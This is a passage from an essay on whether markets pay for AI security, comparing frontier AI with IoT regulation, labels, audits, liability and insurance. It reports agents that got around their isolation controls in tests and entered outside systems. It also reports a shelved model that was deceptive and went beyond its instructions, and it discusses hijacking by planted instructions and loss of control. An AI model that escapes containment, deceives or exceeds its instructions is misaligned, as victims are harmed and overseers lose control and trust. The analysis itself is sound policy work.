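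These figures exaggerate the shift in two ways. First, Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* notes that OpenRouter's users lean towards independent developers, who are more sensitive to price than a bank. In Ramp's broader sample, only 6.1% of businesses that spent money on AI paid for a platform broadly like OpenRouter, up from 4.5% in January. Second, the figures count tokens rather than spending. If every Chinese token in that July week had cost $4.40 per million, the output price of the GLM-5.2 model, and every other token $25, the price of Claude Opus 4.8, then the Chinese models' 57% of tokens would have made up only about 19% of spending.

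Choosing a model that is easier to hijack may also be reasonable. DoorDash, the delivery company, gives Chinese models what its technology chief calls "lower-level work". If a model only tidies up text written by the company's staff, an attacker can't easily plant instructions in that text, so paying more for resistance to hijacking would be a waste.

But not all routine jobs fit that description. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) lists customer service and data extraction among the tasks that businesses can give to cheaper systems. In both, the model reads messages or documents from strangers, which is how hijacking attacks arrive.

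Some buyers do care about security, or at least part of it. Sataua (2026), in *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models*, quotes the researcher Yasir Atalan, who thinks companies like open-weight models partly because they can run them on their own computers and keep their data to themselves. These buyers are paying for protection, since the equipment might cost $30,000. Airbnb said that its use of Chinese models was limited and that it reached them only through certified providers based in the United States.

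Both precautions deal with where the data goes, which a company can see and write into a contract, but they don't make the model harder to hijack. Its weights are the same whether it runs in Hangzhou, in Virginia or on the company's own servers.

The warning about DeepSeek does not apply equally to every cheap Chinese model. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and none succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American ones.

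GLM-5.2 was also a great success. Harpreet Arora of Vercel, which hosts software for developers, told Quartz that developers had adopted it faster than any other model Vercel tracked in 2026. Most of them probably chose it because it was cheap and good at writing code, not because it was more secure. Z.ai had published no results on hijacking when it released the model in mid-June, and CAISI did not publish its own until 17 July, after the rush had begun, though developers could have tested the model's resistance themselves.

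A proper answer would need an experiment like the coupon study of smart speakers, with companies choosing between AI services that differ only in price and in a hijacking rate they have reason to believe. The spending figures can't replace it because they fit two explanations about equally well. Buyers may pay for security they can put in a contract and overlook the rest, or they may know about the rest and value it less than a 90% discount.

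## Which AI risks would even a well-informed buyer not pay to reduce?

A bank that knew exactly how secure each AI model was would probably pay more for an agent that attackers found hard to hijack, since a hijacked agent could give away the bank's files. Even with that knowledge, it would have much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same model to attack a power station, because the damage to the power station is an externality.

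### Who gains from each protection

| Protection | Who gains | Who has a reason to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping customers' data confidential | Mainly the buyer | Buyers who can recognise it |
| Agents that resist hijacking | Mainly the buyer | Buyers who can recognise it |
| Keeping model weights from competitors | The developer | The developer |
| Keeping model weights from criminals and foreign states | Mainly outsiders | The developer, in part |
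| Refusing to help with cyberattacks or weapons | Outsiders | Almost nobody in the market |
| Stopping agents from breaking into other people's systems | Mainly outsiders | The developer, in part |
| Preventing loss of control | Everyone | Almost nobody acting alone |

The categories overlap, because an agent that resists hijacking protects both the bank and the customers whose addresses are in the bank's files. The bank will pay to protect those customers only to the extent that it expects complaints, lawsuits or lost business if they are harmed.

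Even a perfectly informed buyer might not pay to reduce the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. A bank, for example, could choose the cheaper model even though it would be among the victims, because its choice barely changes the chance of such a disaster and it benefits from other buyers' caution whether or not it contributes.

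Protecting outsiders involves both safety and security. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network without being told to, that is a safety failure for the developer and a security breach for the hospital. Because the developer has to treat its own agent as a possible attacker, many of the remedies are ordinary security measures that a standard could require, such as isolated networks and restricted access.

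### Why developers protect their own weights

A developer has a reason to protect a frontier model's weights even if no customer asks it to, because a competitor that copied them would avoid the cost of training the model. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) also points out that a company that can keep an innovation secret can win more of the market by continuing to sell the better product.

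However, a developer's own loss from theft limits what it will spend on security, and that loss depends on who the thief is. A rival laboratory could take its customers. A criminal gang that wants the model for writing malicious software takes hardly any customers, though the gang's victims may lose a great deal. The same is true of an intelligence service, unless it passes the weights to companies at home. Developers therefore have more reason to pay for defences against corporate spies than for the far more expensive defences at the top of RAND's scale.

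The commercial value of stolen weights also falls as newer models replace them. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT-6 models in September 2026 (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Once customers have moved to a newer model, theft of the old one costs the developer little, but the old model can still help a criminal.

### A worked example

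A hypothetical developer could buy a security upgrade for $200 million a year. The upgrade would cut its own expected losses by $120 million and add $50 million in sales, assumed to be pure profit. It would also spare outsiders $1 billion in expected harm.

The developer declines the upgrade because it would spend $200 million to gain $170 million. The upgrade is worth $1.17 billion to everyone combined, nearly six times its cost.

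The earlier example of the smart device had no term for the seller's own losses. If we call these *d*, the developer buys the upgrade only when

*qb* + *d* > *c*

where *b* is the benefit to buyers, *q* the share of buyers who recognise it, and *c* the cost. Here *b* is $50 million, *d* is $120 million and *c* is $200 million. We can assume that *q* is already 1, so no label or audit report could add to sales.

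The developer is only $30 million short, and any one of these changes would reverse its decision:

- The upgrade costs less than $170 million.
- It saves the developer more than $150 million of its own losses.
- It adds more than $80 million in sales.
- The developer has to pay for more than 3% of the harm to outsiders.

Even with every buyer fully informed, sales would have to be more than 60% higher than the original estimate. But it would be enough for the developer to bear a small share of the harm to outsiders, because that harm is so large. If outsiders stood to lose only $100 million, the developer would have to bear 30% of that loss.

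### Safeguards that cost sales

The upgrade in the example attracts some customers, but other safeguards may drive customers away. A model that refuses to help write malicious software protects outsiders from the model's users. Criminals would pay to have the refusals removed. Honest customers gain almost nothing from the refusals and sometimes lose, as when the model won't help a company's security tester attack the company's own network.

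For these customers, *b* is negative. If the upgrade still attracted $50 million in sales but drove away $100 million by making the model refuse more often, the developer's shortfall would grow from $30 million to $130 million. The developer would then have to bear more than 13% of the harm to outsiders for the upgrade to pay for itself.

Restricting access can also reduce sales. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with customers approved one at a time. Customers waiting for approval may buy from somebody else. Restrictions may also shut out some defenders. Willison (2026) argues in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that unequal access to models is hurting efforts to secure software. If so, restricting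 release reduces the benefit to outsiders that justifies it.

Monitoring also uses computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its models during training and testing adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run them. OpenAI did not have computing to spare. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of demand for Astra.

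These examples show costs and delays, but they don't measure lost sales, and being late does not always hurt a company. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that later entrants often do better because they can learn from the first company's research and mistakes. Business buyers also put off AI projects because they are uncertain about the risks, so a cautious developer may win some of them over. But these buyers mostly worry about risks to themselves. They might pay for a safeguard that keeps an agent within its instructions, but they don't have the same reason to pay for one that stops it from helping a criminal.

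### When markets reward responsible development

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked when a company would develop AI responsibly without being forced to. They defined responsible development as keeping the risk of harm to users and society at a level most people would tolerate, and having acceptable evidence that the risk was that low. A responsible company would test its systems thoroughly, delay a release if necessary, and abandon projects it could not make safe enough.

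One argument is that markets reward safety if companies and their customers both know how safe each product is, and customers choose the safer one. A careless company then loses sales and reputation, and may face lawsuits or new regulation.

Frontier AI does not meet these conditions well, since even developers struggle to predict when their models will fail. Waiting for failures to show customers the risk is dangerous if a failure could be irreversible.

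Lawsuits can make a developer pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what it can afford. An expected harm of $1 billion a year might come from a one-in-10,000 annual chance of a $10 trillion disaster. Suppose the developer in the worked example were held liable for all of it but could pay only $20 billion before going bankrupt. Its expected bill would be $2 million a year, far too little to close the $30 million gap. Askell and colleagues warn that this limit may lead companies to give too little weight to extreme risks.

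Competition further weakens the incentive to spend on safety. If one developer spends less on safety and moves faster, its rivals have a reason to do the same. This can lead to a "race to the bottom", in which developers stay in roughly the same order but build riskier systems than any of them wanted.

The paper describes this as a game between two developers. The table shows invented payoffs for one developer, and the other faces the same choice.

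| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 10 | 2 |
| Developer cuts corners | 12 | 5 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival is careful, being careful is the better choice when

10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 12*p* + 5(1 − *p*)

This requires *p* to be greater than 3, which is impossible for a probability. Both developers therefore cut corners and get 5, though each would get 10 if both were careful.

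Suppose customers or regulators now punish carelessness, so that a developer who cuts corners while its rival is careful gets 8 instead of 12. Being careful is then the better choice when *p* is above 0.6. If a careful developer whose rival cuts corners also gets 4 instead of 2, *p* only has to be above one third.

So buyers can make a difference without paying the full cost of protecting outsiders, by making it easier for developers to trust one another. Askell and colleagues identify five things that help: more trust, a larger gain when everyone is careful, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from cheating, and a larger loss when everyone cuts corners.

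The paper acknowledges that its model assumes being first brings at least a moderate advantage and treats being careful as a yes-or-no choice. For much of the argument, it also assumes that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues do not believe this, and warn that treating companies as if they care only about profit can make it true.

They also ask why drug companies, which gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, lawsuits and customers already make those companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

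### Agents that entered other people's systems

Harm to outsiders from AI agents became real in 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that during security tests in July, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that its own customers' data and products were unaffected.

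Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 records of its own security tests. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models had entered or interacted with the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic and its testing partner, the security firm Irregular, had misunderstood each other and mistakenly left internet access available. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm and suspended tests that might reach the public internet.

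Anthropic revealed a fourth case in September, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026). *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) reports the company's October disclosure that its agents had also interfered with government websites during testing. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

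Buyers had little chance to prevent these incidents. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model, so nobody could have refused to buy it or paid extra for a safer version. A customer who examined every product OpenAI sold would have learned little about how the company isolated experimental models.

The victims were also poorly placed to demand better security. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure did not know about the break-ins until Anthropic told them, and victims cannot complain or sue over a break-in they don't know about. Hugging Face did know, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for computing resources worth $100 million to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. If victims could regularly get sums like that, developers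 would have a much stronger financial reason to contain their agents.

But the law is unsettled. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, points out that hacking is a crime only if done knowingly, and OpenAI may not have meant to attack Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that European regulators may open formal investigations into both companies.

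The incidents also support the concern that developers may not know how dangerous their systems are. Anthropic found its cases only when it reviewed old records after OpenAI's disclosure. A developer cannot weigh the cost of an upgrade against losses it has not noticed.

### What OpenAI gave up without being asked by buyers

The worked example predicts that a developer will turn down expensive protections for outsiders, but OpenAI's behaviour in the second half of 2026 does not fit this very well.

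OpenAI's best-known act of restraint was shelving a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It confirmed the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that in internal tests the model had been too deceptive and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Gangwar, the model was expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help.

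The decision is weaker evidence of OpenAI's concern for outsiders than it first appears, because those faults would hurt customers too. A company that gives an agent access to its accounts does not want the agent to lie about its work or exceed its instructions. OpenAI may have concluded that the model would embarrass it and annoy its buyers. It also had new products to sell, since GPT-6 Astra had come out that month.

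OpenAI's decision to slow its training in August is better evidence. After the Hugging Face incident, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models would behave as intended. OpenAI said that securing its research had brought "great cost and delays". *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company moved resources towards safety. Buyers would have noticed only the later release of the next model.

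Even these measures protected OpenAI as well as outsiders, because the agents had also broken into parts of the company's own research network. OpenAI may have learned from the incident that *d*, its own expected loss in the worked example, was higher than it had thought.

OpenAI also slowed its work on Astra before release because of the model's hacking ability. On 7 August it said it could not rule out a "critical" level of ability, the highest in its own safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model at the critical level, even if the company never plans to release it, so the rule covers a danger that buyers cannot see. However, OpenAI's own leaders decide whether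 the safeguards are good enough. The delay was also probably short, since the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September.

The staged release of GPT-5.6 says less about voluntary restraint, because the US government had asked for it.

### Which motives can survive competition?

Several pressures on OpenAI coincided, so it is hard to say why it acted. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* links the August slowdown to Bernie Sanders's threat of Senate action. Siddiqui reports that by September former researchers were issuing widely shared warnings and employees were resigning. Hutchins suspected that OpenAI was concerned about publicity, and called its disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". The company's leaders may also have believed that the danger was real.

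Of the motives for taking precautions, fear of regulation probably holds up best under competition. A law that binds every developer does not put the careful ones at a disadvantage, and a developer that expects such a law loses little by preparing early. The law already requires some of OpenAI's precautions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's practices for models covered by the EU's AI Act, and says that the Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond current legal requirements. When a rival catches up, a company can most easily drop the precautions that the law does not require.

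Staff have influence because skilled researchers are scarce and can leave for a competitor. This gives a developer a reason to protect outsiders even if its customers do not care about them. But the pressure works only if employees know what the developer is doing and are willing to quit, and if a rival with a better safety record is hiring.

Reputation is a less dependable incentive. It mattered after the Hugging Face incident because the incident was public, and the need to protect it gives a company a reason to hide the next one. Still, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records and publish what it found. Askell and colleagues predict that trust can build this way, as one company's openness makes it easier for another to be open in return.

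Sincere belief can lead a company to accept a loss, but competition limits how large the loss can be and how long it can last. Beliefs can also change. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, later left OpenAI and accused it of "rewriting history" about its cautious release of GPT-2, an early language model. Fortune (2025) reports that he thought the company's new account favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Eighteen months later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without such evidence, so its attitude may have changed again.

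A developer with a large lead can be more cautious than one with a rival close behind. Askell and colleagues expect close competition to make cooperation harder, because each company gains more by cheating and trusts the other less. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) takes up their argument and warns that competition can push some developers to take greater risks even if most would prefer to be careful.

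*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI said pausing had hurt its competitive position and argued that a laboratory holding back alone can fall behind. OpenAI has an interest in seeing its rivals slow down too. But its argument matches the game above, and a company that cared nothing for outsiders would have had less reason to pause.

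It has also promised to work with other frontier laboratories on voluntary standards, with or without government support. This supports the idea, suggested by Google DeepMind's framework, that developers might accept a stricter rule for everyone than they would follow alone. At a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a pause coordinated with rivals, but Siddiqui reports that consensus may be difficult. OpenAI expects advanced hacking ability to spread beyond a few American laboratories before long, and each new developer with that ability would also have to join the agreement.

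## What can make a standard stricter than its buyers demand?

Regulation may put the most durable pressure on AI developers, but governments can also raise standards through labels, their own purchases, and rules about who tests products and who pays for damage. Makers of connected devices have dealt with these remedies for several years, and their experience gives some idea of what each could do for AI.

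### Legal minimums for connected devices

The British government first tried persuasion, publishing a voluntary code of practice with 13 guidelines for consumer IoT products in March 2018. ETSI followed with a technical specification in 2019 and a full European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020, both also voluntary.

The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act took away part of that freedom on 29 April 2024. Manufacturers of connected products for British consumers now have three specific duties:

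- Any password must be unique and hard to guess.
- The manufacturer must publish a contact for reporting security flaws, and say when people who report one will get a reply.
- The manufacturer must state the minimum period for which it will supply security updates.

The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus up to £20,000 a day if the breach continues.

*Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for Britain's technology ministry (DSIT), surveyed 33 manufacturers in the months before the rules took effect. The manufacturers generally found the rules easy to meet, except the one on update periods. Yet only 17 had met the password rule for all their products (some of the others said it did not apply to them), and only 9 had published update periods for everything they sold. At least 85% expected to comply with each rule by the deadline.

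This supports the ZigBee argument's second premise, that firms skimp on security when buyers do not pay for it. Many manufacturers did not make a simple fix for more than five years while it was only a recommendation, then planned to make it once they faced a deadline and a fine. The sample is small, though the researchers had identified 394 manufacturers, and it probably overstates compliance because some refused to take part for fear of revealing that they did not comply.

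Evidence from after the deadline is more modest. The annual survey behind the IoT Security Foundation's *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (2026) checks whether device makers publish a way to report security flaws. The share that did was 35.59% in 2024, according to Rowe's *Consumer IoT product vulnerability disclosure*, and 40.53% (199 of 491 companies) in 2025, according to IoT Insider. Some of the other 292 may not sell in Britain, and there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without the law.

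Commsrisk reports that the best-known brands did better and warns shoppers to be careful on Amazon. A law aimed at manufacturers has trouble reaching an obscure company that sells through another company's website. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure* reports that the consumer group Which? wanted the Act to cover online marketplaces.

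The three duties would have done little to secure ZigBee Light Link, because its shared master key was a cryptographic key rather than a password, and touchlink would have remained legal. The full ETSI standard is more demanding. For example, it calls for each device to have its own key for checking software updates, which would have blocked a step in the light-bulb worm. Parliament made the easiest parts of the standard compulsory but left this provision voluntary.

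The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further. It entered into force in December 2024, and most of its duties were set to apply from December 2027, so nobody can measure its full effect yet. Mandalari and Stocker write that manufacturers must assess and document each product's security risks, ship it with secure settings, deal with vulnerabilities, and supply updates for a defined support period. Under such a law, a company selling touchlink bulbs would have had to consider what a stranger with a powerful transmitter could do.

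The Act also gives standards bodies a reason to be strict. A standard that manufacturers cannot follow without breaking the law is useless to anyone who wants to sell in Europe, whatever buyers think of its security.

However, most manufacturers will assess their own compliance, and the Act relies on words such as "appropriate" and "effective". Mandalari and Stocker warn that compliance could become mere paperwork. A device may encrypt its connections without checking who is at the other end. Riskier products need an outside assessor, but manufacturers may look for a less rigorous one.

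### Legal minimums for frontier AI

The EU's AI Act also sets a legal minimum for frontier developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to investigate developers and fine them up to 3% of yearly sales for breaking the Act's rules on transparency and reducing risk.

Would a fine of that size change a developer's decision? The hypothetical developer in the previous section was $30 million short of a reason to buy an upgrade that would spare outsiders $1 billion in harm. Let *s* be the chance that skipping the upgrade leads to a fine, and *F* the size of the fine. The developer now buys the upgrade when

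*qb* + *d* + *sF* > *c*

A company with yearly sales of $20 billion can be fined at most $600 million. If the chance of that fine is just over 5%, that is enough to close the gap. But this assumes that the law requires the upgrade.

The first test of the Act's reach came within weeks. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. The Commission had asked both companies for details, including whether the agents had reached any organisation based in the EU. The article reports that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, though the Commission says only that it is assessing the replies.

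The Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. Lawyers contest this, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). If the lawyers are right, *s* is zero for experimental models, and buyers cannot influence those models either.

California and New York have set lighter penalties. California's law requires large developers' safety frameworks to cover how they protect unreleased model weights, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Even if the developer in the example were certain to pay that once, a $29 million gap would remain. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

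These laws mainly hold developers to their own promises. This makes a broken promise public, which may hurt a developer more than the fine, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. The UK law avoids this problem for passwords because Parliament wrote the rule itself.

### Labels

The United States chose a voluntary label for connected devices, the Cyber Trust Mark. The Federal Communications Commission's *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024), the rule that set up the scheme, cites industry groups that argued manufacturers would adopt a voluntary label more readily.

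No products carrying the US Cyber Trust Mark have reached shoppers yet. The Biden administration announced the mark in July 2023. UL, the safety-testing company chosen to lead the scheme, withdrew in December 2025, partly because the FCC's chairman was concerned about UL's ties to China. In April 2026 the FCC replaced it with the ioXt Alliance, a non-profit certification body (FCC, 2026, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*). In November the FCC was still asking for advice on how to design and renew the label and how to check products after sale (Geller, 2026, *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*). The commissioner in charge hopes labelled products will reach shoppers within a year (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*).

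The delay had more to do with politics and administration than with buyers, but manufacturers also have a reason to hesitate. The law firm Wiley notes in *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* that the FCC declined to protect participants from lawsuits. A company that displays the mark makes a claim about security that a customer could later use against it in court, which will probably reduce participation. But careless companies have the most to fear from a lawsuit, so the mark may avoid the problem Edelman found with website seals, which attracted the wrong applicants.

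Singapore has had a four-level security label since October 2020. Manufacturers vouch for their own products at the lower two levels. The upper two require laboratory tests, which at the top level include an attempt to break in. The label is voluntary for most products but compulsory for Wi-Fi routers, which criminals can use to attack other people. Compulsion makes sense there because even a perfect label does not make buyers account for harm to others.

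A label with several levels also gives manufacturers something to gain by exceeding the minimum, which a single mark like the American one does not. How much they gain depends on whether shoppers read the level. In the British experiment described earlier, even a mediocre grade D doubled the odds that people would choose a device, so manufacturers may get much of the benefit from the lowest level.

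A label for AI would be harder to design. A search found no government scheme that labels AI models for security. A government laboratory could publish the share of planted instructions that an agent follows, as CAISI already does for some models, and companies could compare the numbers before buying. But the result would apply only to the version tested and the attacks known at the time. The risk to a buyer would also depend on the tools the buyer connects, since a hijacked agent with access to a bank account can do more damage than one that only corrects spelling.

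An AI label would therefore need a version number and an expiry date, and the testing laboratory would have to keep some of its attacks secret so developers could not train for them. Large companies might use such a label to choose an agent, but it would do little to make them pay to guard model weights against a foreign state.

### Large buyers

A government can require security in the devices it buys without regulating every device sold. The US IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020 required NIST to write security guidelines for connected devices. It bars federal agencies from buying devices that would prevent them from following those guidelines, unless an official grants a waiver. A manufacturer can make a secure model for the government and leave its other products unchanged, although a common standard makes this harder because all the products have to work together.

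Purchasing rules can also create the first demand for a label. In June 2025 an executive order called for rules that would, by 4 January 2027, require vendors to put the Cyber Trust Mark on consumer IoT products sold to federal agencies. The label's design was still unsettled in November 2026, so that date looks very hard to meet.

Private buyers can also set security terms if they are big enough. *Standardisation and Certification of the 'Internet of Things'* (2017), a study of connected-device regulation by Leverett, Clayton and Anderson for the European Commission, mentions the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group with its own security requirements for medical devices. Few other healthcare providers can afford to do the same. Hospitals without security expertise end up arguing with manufacturers, who tell them to block attacks at the hospital's firewall.

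The largest buyer of AI has begun to set its own security terms. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering threats such as data poisoning and theft, and to build the framework into its contracts. This could have a wider effect than a rule about devices. A developer cannot easily protect the Pentagon's copy of a model's weights while leaving other copies exposed, so one customer's demand could protect everybody. But the developer might instead build a separate model for the military, in which case other customers would not benefit.

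Civilian agencies rely on FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services. It uses security controls from NIST's general catalogue, which were written for ordinary computer systems. Like a SOC 2 report, FedRAMP approval therefore gives an agency little information about how easy a model is to hijack.

### Why vendors choose lenient laboratories

Labels, laws and purchasing rules all depend on somebody checking the product. Leverett and colleagues observe that a vendor who needs a security test to help sell a product will look for the laboratory that gives it "the easiest ride". Earlier, in 2012, Steven Murdoch, Mike Bond and Ross Anderson examined why certified products fail to meet security standards. Morgner and Benenson cite both papers for the finding that vendors often prefer relaxed evaluations.

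Suppose a strict laboratory charges $50,000 and finds a flaw that costs $200,000 to repair, while a lenient one charges $40,000 and finds nothing. Both tests lead to the same certificate. The strict laboratory costs the vendor $210,000 more, and if buyers see only the certificate, the extra spending brings no extra sales. Strict laboratories will therefore lose customers to lenient ones.

This is worse than the competition between standards bodies in Lerner and Tirole's model, where users know which bodies are lenient. Few people who see a certificate will know which laboratory did the test, let alone how strict that laboratory is.

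Governments tried to solve this with the Common Criteria, a scheme in which a national authority licenses the laboratories. Leverett and colleagues report that some government and banking systems use certified components, but that certifying whole systems is expensive. A certificate also applies to one product, usually in one configuration. Flaws in how two products interact are harder to find, and each vendor can blame the other. MCP would have a similar problem, since a client and two servers might each pass a test and still leak a user's messages when connected.

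Testing the whole organisation is better, ideally with a *red team*, a group that attacks without warning the security staff. But the results usually stay private. Testers may find a flaw in a widely used product and advise their client to report it, but the client may refuse. A few weeks later, they may find the same flaw at another company. A standard could require disclosure to the vendor, so that a test benefits more than the customer who paid for it.

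A search found no study of whether AI developers shop around for lenient auditors. They face the same temptation whenever they choose the auditor, pay for the audit and decide what to publish, and the accounting profession's warnings about SOC 2 suggest the danger is real.

Government institutes are a promising alternative. In May 2026, Microsoft agreed to work with CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain (ITPro, *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*). Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) says that tests for national security risks depend on expertise that only such institutes and the agencies they work with have.

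These institutes do not depend on developers' fees, which removes the main reason for leniency. But they can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access, and an institute might soften its criticism to keep that access. A legal right to test the most capable models would remove this pressure, but it would also give the government more power over what developers release.

### Liability and insurance

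Liability means that whoever causes harm has to pay for it. In the worked example's terms, it moves part of *e*, the harm to outsiders, into *d*, the developer's own loss. The law can do this without requiring particular security measures.

Car makers resisted liability for decades, arguing that an injured person should sue the driver, who could then sue whoever had sold the car. People began trying to sue manufacturers over defects in 1917, but most manufacturers gave safety a low priority until Ralph Nader's campaign in the 1960s. Leverett and colleagues think the software industry has resisted liability just as hard.

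Since 1985, an EU directive has stopped manufacturers from using a contract to escape liability for deaths and injuries caused by defective products. But it did not cover services. Leverett and colleagues pointed out that a company could be liable for a fault in a satellite navigation device but not for the same fault in an online map. They expected vendors to move dangerous functions online unless the law changed.

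The EU has since changed it. A revised directive covers software, including AI systems and programs used over the internet, and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. This removes a way to avoid liability that would have suited AI companies particularly well. But the directive entitles only individuals to compensation, for harm such as injury, damage to private property and lost personal data. A company like Hugging Face could not use it to recover the cost of a break-in.

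Morgner and Benenson thought lawsuits might eventually give companies a financial reason to improve security. Their examples were a $14.7 billion settlement over Volkswagen's diesel emissions and class actions over Samsung's fire-prone phones and Ford's faulty touchscreens, none of which involved hackers. Proving that an insecure light bulb caused a loss is much harder than proving that a phone caught fire. Even an obvious injury can take years to trace to software. In the 1980s, faults in the Therac radiation machine injured or killed several patients, and public safety reports took five years to appear.

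Insurance could make companies pay each year for the risk of a future lawsuit. Tomei and colleagues cite American commercial property owners who installed new roofs and made other improvements when they faced higher premiums. They expect AI insurers to reward careful companies similarly, and say cyber insurers have already encouraged better security by offering lower premiums and refusing cover.

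Leverett and colleagues were less impressed by insurers' record up to 2017. Cyber losses had long been too small a part of business insurance to interest insurers much. That began to change when American states required companies to tell customers about data breaches, because notifying 50 million people is expensive. Insurers still could not afford a penetration test of every customer, and they mostly studied how much companies had lost rather than which flaws attackers had used. Both accounts can be true if insurance improves security only after a law has made the losses visible.

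AI adds another difficulty, because many companies rely on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, about ten companies will claim in a typical year, for a total of $100 million. If all the companies use one model and would lose the money together through a single flaw, the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of $10 billion in claims. The expected yearly cost is the same, but far fewer insurers could survive a loss that large. Tomei and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, which pass such losses to investors.

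A search found no public account of what insurers now ask frontier developers about their security. Insurers will charge only for losses they might have to cover, so if the law does not make a developer pay for the harm its stolen model does to strangers, its insurer has no reason to care how well the developer guards the weights.

### Morgner and Benenson's five recommendations

Morgner and Benenson, who did not expect the market to correct itself, made five recommendations to the bodies that write IoT standards. AI practice meets some of them better than others.

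| Recommendation | Reason | How far AI practice meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Define the attacker and the security goals | Designers otherwise overlook threats | Well in the EU code and the SL5 draft, less well in general standards |
| Stop giving consumers weaker security than businesses | Consumer products end up in industry too | Mostly for the models themselves, less for the controls around them |
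| Create a membership level for academics | Company engineers know the business goals too well | Partly: academics sit on the EU committee but cannot join the Frontier Model Forum |
| Test security without a conflict of interest | Laboratories compete by being lenient | Partly: government institutes test some models by agreement |
| Define and enforce an update policy | Updating old products brings no profit | Easily done for hosted services, but not for downloaded models |

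The AI field has made the most progress on the first recommendation. Morgner and Benenson suggested that designers could adapt one attacker model to many products. RAND's levels serve this purpose because different developers and standards can refer to the same scale.

The second has been easier for AI than it was for ZigBee. Consumers and companies often use the same underlying model, so training that makes that model harder to hijack protects both. Companies still get extras, such as central control over which MCP servers their staff can use. A small business with a consumer account doesn't get these, much like the factories that Morgner and Benenson found using household lights.

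For the third, they suggested that standards bodies might pay academics to take part. This would suit AI, because the people best able to criticise a developer's defences often work for its competitors. But academics cannot judge defences they are not allowed to see, and developers have good reasons to keep some details secret.

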